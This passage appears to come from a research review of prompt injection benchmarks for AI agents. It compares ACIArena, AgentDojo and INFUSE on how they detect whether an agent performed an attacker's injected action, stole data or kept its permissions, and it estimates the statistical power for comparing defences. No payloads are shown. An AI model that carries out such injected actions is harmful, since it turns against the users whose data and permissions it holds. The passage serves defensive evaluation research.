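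No column meets every requirement. ACIArena is the only one with real pipelines, but it measures theft only by the final answer. AgentDojo has a more suitable test of success. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it uses fixed code to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, which avoids the errors of an AI judge. But *AutoDojo* notes that most studies using AgentDojo report a single average over all its attacks. The quickest way to compare defences fairly may be to add working tools and AgentDojo-style checks to ACIArena's pipelines, then write the three payloads to a common template.

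Some of the missing results may need no new runs. Nguyen and colleagues have published INFUSE's logs, which give every attack a category. Their main defence tests comprise 5,130 runs across four categories of payload and six conditions (five defences and an undefended baseline). Each combination therefore has about 214 runs on average, close to the 200 needed to tell 20% from 10%. The runs reuse only 20 attacks, so the real precision would be lower, and none of the 20 steals data. Still, anyone with the logs could check whether hardened prompts protect permissions as effectively as records.
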